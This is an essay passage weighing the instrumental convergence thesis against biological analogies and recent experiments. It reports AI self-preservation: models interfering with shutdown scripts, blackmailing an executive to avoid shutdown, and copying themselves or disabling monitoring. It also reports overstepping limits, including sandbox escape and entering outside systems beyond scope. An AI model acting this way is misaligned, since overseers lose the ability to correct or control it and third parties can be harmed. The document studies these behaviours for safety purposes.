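Finally, Sia tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others. If her desires are random, today's prize has a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that the same tendency can lead her to risk her survival. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette could lead to many more choices, so if her desires are random she will often prefer it, even though it might kill her.

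A bias toward an outcome also needn't make that outcome likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that his three biases give at most weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in reply to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility and that their utility functions are random. He proposes several definitions of power. On the simplest, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every prospect (a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes) that the other offers and at least one more. An agent with a random utility function is more likely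 than not to choose the more powerful position. Surviving usually gives an agent more power than dying, because a surviving agent could do nothing, which would have roughly the same results as being dead.

This definition also avoids the Dreamland problem. Dreamland has many states, but it doesn't offer the prospects available outside, and an agent that stays outside loses nothing as long as it can enter later. However, the definition rarely applies exactly, since most real choices close off some prospects and open up others.

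Tarsney proves that no definition can fix this completely. Unless we know more about the agents' goals, we cannot rank every pair of positions by power so that random agents always tend to choose the higher-ranked one. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

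An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power will at least partly limit another's.

The exception to the ranking problem is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is most useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-total control. He thinks it may have relatively little predictive value when many agents have similar power and trying to gain more is risky and means giving up other things.

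## The case against reading AI goals off biology

### Horns and coffee

Animals don't appear in the theorems about power, but many critics think the fear of power-seeking machines comes from what people know about animals. The only intelligent agents people have known are products of evolution, so people expect an intelligent machine to want what evolved creatures want.

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, is an adaptation that does not itself create a drive to dominate. In their view, we associate intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used their intelligence to gain rank. Animals also have a survival instinct, because natural selection favoured those that stayed alive. AI systems have no such history, so LeCun and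 Zador conclude that the intelligence of these systems can serve whatever goals people set.

They cite elephants as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. This is a good comparison, since the sexes presumably differ little in intelligence. But it concerns dominance, and female elephants still avoid danger and look for water, behaviours that are closer to the instrumental values on Bostrom's list than dominance is.

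The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy example in an online argument reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, with probability p, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses it. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot therefore presses it whenever p is above zero. It does this without a built-in survival instinct, because being switched off would prevent it from fetching the coffee.

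LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards or a way to add them later. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Both replies amount to adding a penalty for pressing the button. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the penalty for harming the person is h, the robot presses the button only if p, the chance of a shutdown, is greater than h. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of a shutdown, any penalty above 0.01 is enough to deter it.

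The penalty solves the toy example but covers only the harm the designer thought of. The robot could still lock the door. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun also pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent engineers had given a powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, since the engineers chose a bad objective and then replaced it, but the software couldn't resist the change. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated the argument, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of success where Russell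 would not.

LeCun also used biology to support his own view, arguing that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. This doesn't follow, because an orangutan that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others, in which case even a perfect planner in its position wouldn't try.

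### Goals that expire and goals that compete

The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in an essay for Human Progress about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills crew members who plan to disconnect it. He thinks the instrumental convergence thesis itself projects biology onto machines through the word "goal". Evolved creatures have lasting goals that carry over from one situation to another. A chess program's goal exists only within a game, and no chess program resists when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Boudry says designers should make an AI's goals conditional and time-limited, so that it pursues them only while running and always subject to further instructions. Designers could also, he adds, set the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

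Boudry is right that Omohundro's argument needs a goal that extends into the future, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee one. But a time limit on the goal shortens the motive for self-preservation without removing it. A robot with an hour to fetch coffee has reason to stay on for that hour. Counting reward only while the robot is running doesn't remove the motive either, because the robot can then get more reward by running longer. If it expects 10 more units of reward from staying on, it will be indifferent to shutdown only if shutdown also gives it 10 units. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) connects this requirement with earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

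Specifying a goal is also different from producing a system that has it, because developers train language models instead of writing goals into them.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the idea of an agent with one overriding goal. Evolution gave organisms many separate mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Fear, hunger and attachment respond to different things, and nothing in the animal combines them into a single utility score, so a plan that is extreme by one standard will usually conflict with another. Heylighen thinks language models have a rudimentary version of this, because they learn from text that expresses many human values. He says a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using people as raw material.

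This supports Thorstad's point that an agent's other goals may outweigh its reasons to seek power, but it doesn't remove those reasons. The animals Heylighen describes have many competing values, and apart from exceptions such as salmon, they still protect themselves. Competing values mainly keep an agent from pursuing one thing regardless of what else it loses.

Heylighen also argues that the dangerous plans are impossible to compute. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and there is no limit to what might interfere with a paperclip factory. He is right that no agent could anticipate every obstacle, but an agent can notice one without listing them all. Chess programs play superbly without examining every sequence, and Omohundro's robot only has to see the operator reaching for the plug.

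### Breeding and running wild

If AI systems were themselves evolving by natural selection, biology would be direct evidence about them as well as an analogy. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will subject them to it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, set out his argument before replying to it. Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection:

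- *Variation.* The members of a population differ.
- *Differential fitness.* Some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
- *Heredity.* Offspring tend to inherit what made their parents succeed or fail.

There are many AI systems, they differ, and developers copy the features of some more than others. Hendrycks expects this selection to produce selfish machines, because natural selection produces altruism only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who can return favours. He doubts that those circumstances will hold between people and far more capable AI. On his argument, selection would favour systems that protect themselves even if they don't reason about their survival.

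Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. People have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and the outcome depends on that. Boudry and Friederich compare current AI development to domestication, in which people control reproduction. Engineers built GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Engineers also borrow ideas from unrelated systems and sometimes start from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small inherited changes.

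Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Breeders can also produce traits they never planned, through what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people alter a breed simply by favouring certain animals. Something similar may have happened with chatbots. Heylighen says selection for pleasing users makes AI sycophantic, and that chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions, which is presumably not what developers wanted. We should therefore expect AI systems to have the traits developers reward, including some they would reject if they noticed them.

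An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness Hendrycks set out to explain. Their reply answers Hendrycks but not Bostrom, who argues that a system has reason to hide any goal its developers would remove, selfish or not. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper.

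They agree with Hendrycks that one case is dangerous. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing power, natural selection could favour those that were hardest to switch off. Domestic animals similarly become feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. Boudry's essay leans towards a ban on self-replicating AI for this reason. Self-preservation would evolve in such systems much as it does in animals, so biology would be a much better guide to their goals.

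### Three explanations for what models do

The critics' case depends heavily on what developers select for, so it matters what they have produced so far. A model that resists shutdown or takes resources might be doing so for any of three reasons, or a mixture of them:

- *Means-end reasoning.* The model works out that staying on, or having the resource, will help with its task.
- *Rewarded habit.* Training rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, and it now does so without working out whether this serves a goal.
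- *Imitation.* The model learned from human writing how people and fictional machines behave in such situations.

Bostrom's thesis describes only means-end reasoning. A habit rewarded in training would be more like an evolved trait, and if different developers produced the same habit through very different training, it would resemble convergent evolution.

People evolved to fear death and wrote about it, and language models learned from what they wrote. If a model protected itself because it imitated that writing, its self-protection would have the same origin as ours, just as two bird species have feathers because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Bostrom's method of prediction by inheritance would apply, but the model's behavior would not be evidence about whether a mind with a separate origin would also protect itself.

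Adding more models wouldn't solve this problem, because companies train their models on much of the same human writing and in similar ways. Sixteen models that behave alike are therefore closer to one family of lizards than to 16 independent origins. Chin argues that similar results from different laboratories and different companies' models make the pattern more credible, and they do make it less likely that one company's training or one badly designed test is responsible.

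### Shutdown and blackmail

The independent laboratory Palisade Research tested shutdown resistance in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. In October, Palisade made it clearer that shutdown took priority over all other instructions. Resistance fell but persisted in most models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

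Means-end reasoning could explain this, since a model can't finish the problems after it shuts down. Palisade suggested that habits rewarded in training might be part of the cause. Developers often train models on maths and coding by rewarding correct final answers, which may teach them to work around obstacles, including instructions.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which fits imitation better. A model that cared only about its current problems would probably lose the chance to finish them whether or not the shutdown was permanent, but permanence matters a great deal to people and to the characters in their stories. It would also matter to a model with longer-term goals, so the finding doesn't settle the question.

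In Anthropic's blackmail test, also from 2025, 16 models from several companies had access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Anthropic had removed the less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal, and several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail the executive.

Boudry attributes the model's blackmail to imitation. The details of the scenario all pointed towards blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend faced execution, so the model produced the obvious next scene. Heylighen is more optimistic about imitation, because he thinks most published writing condemns such behaviour. But people have also written many stories about blackmailers, and the scenario resembled them.

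Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. This counts against the role-play explanation, since a model that was only continuing a story should have been at least as willing when it recognised the story as fiction. But Claude may have behaved better in those cases because it suspected a test.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI had reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Newer Claude models score at or near zero. If stories can reduce blackmail, Claude may have first picked it up partly from other stories. But the training might have worked by giving Claude values that outweighed its reasons for blackmail, so the original behaviour could still have come from means-end reasoning.

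Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, varied the goal in its 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1. Given a strongly worded goal and evidence that its developers would replace it, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. With a strongly worded goal, it tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests, compared with less than 1% without the strong wording. Means-end reasoning would produce this difference, but o1 might also have taken the forceful wording as a cue for a more dramatic story. Apollo was testing what o1 could do, not how it normally behaves.

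### Taking what helps

There is less reason to suspect that stories about survival explain a model's behavior when nobody threatens it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which the model faces no threat. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Something outside the sandbox would help with the task, but the model has no permission to use it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test covers 26 flawed environments and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a secure outer sandbox.

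Anthropic counted how often models used outside resources without reasonable justification. 杨 gives figures of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6–1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The newest models still used outside resources, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios.

Means-end reasoning and rewarded habit both fit these results better than imitation does. The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is evidence against the view that more capable models will always take more. Anthropic isn't sure what caused the fall, but its researchers suspect that training on boundaries helped. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this because it covers tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them.

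Some models have overstepped in ways that affected real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

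Anthropic also found overstepping in its ordinary monitoring of Mythos 5.1, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic says the overstepping served the user's task, not an independent goal. Heylighen would expect this, because he thinks a language model's goals always depend on its user's. But instrumental convergence doesn't require an independent goal, since the chess robot guards its plug to serve a goal its builder gave it. A bigger difference is that these models took things for the task in hand, whereas Bostrom also argues that some agents will accumulate resources for the long term.

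### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results with what each explanation leads us to expect.

| Change | Means-end reasoning | Rewarded habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make shutdown help the model's task | It accepts shutdown | It resists if shutdown resembles obstacles in training | It still resists |
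| Replace shutdown with a fault that stops the task | It interferes about as much | It interferes if the fault resembles obstacles in training | It interferes less |
| Test the same model before and after reward training | Resistance rises if planning improves | Resistance rises after training that rewards getting past obstacles | Resistance is already present before |
| Remove writing about survival and rogue AI from the training text | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls sharply |

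The last of these changes would be hard to make, because concern for survival is so common in human writing. Researchers could avoid the problem by training agents from scratch in simulated worlds, with no human text and with many different goals. If most of the agents learned to protect themselves, they could not have learned it from human writing. To tell whether the agents were reasoning or acting from habit, researchers would then need to expose them to a threat that they had never met in training but could foresee from what they knew about their world.
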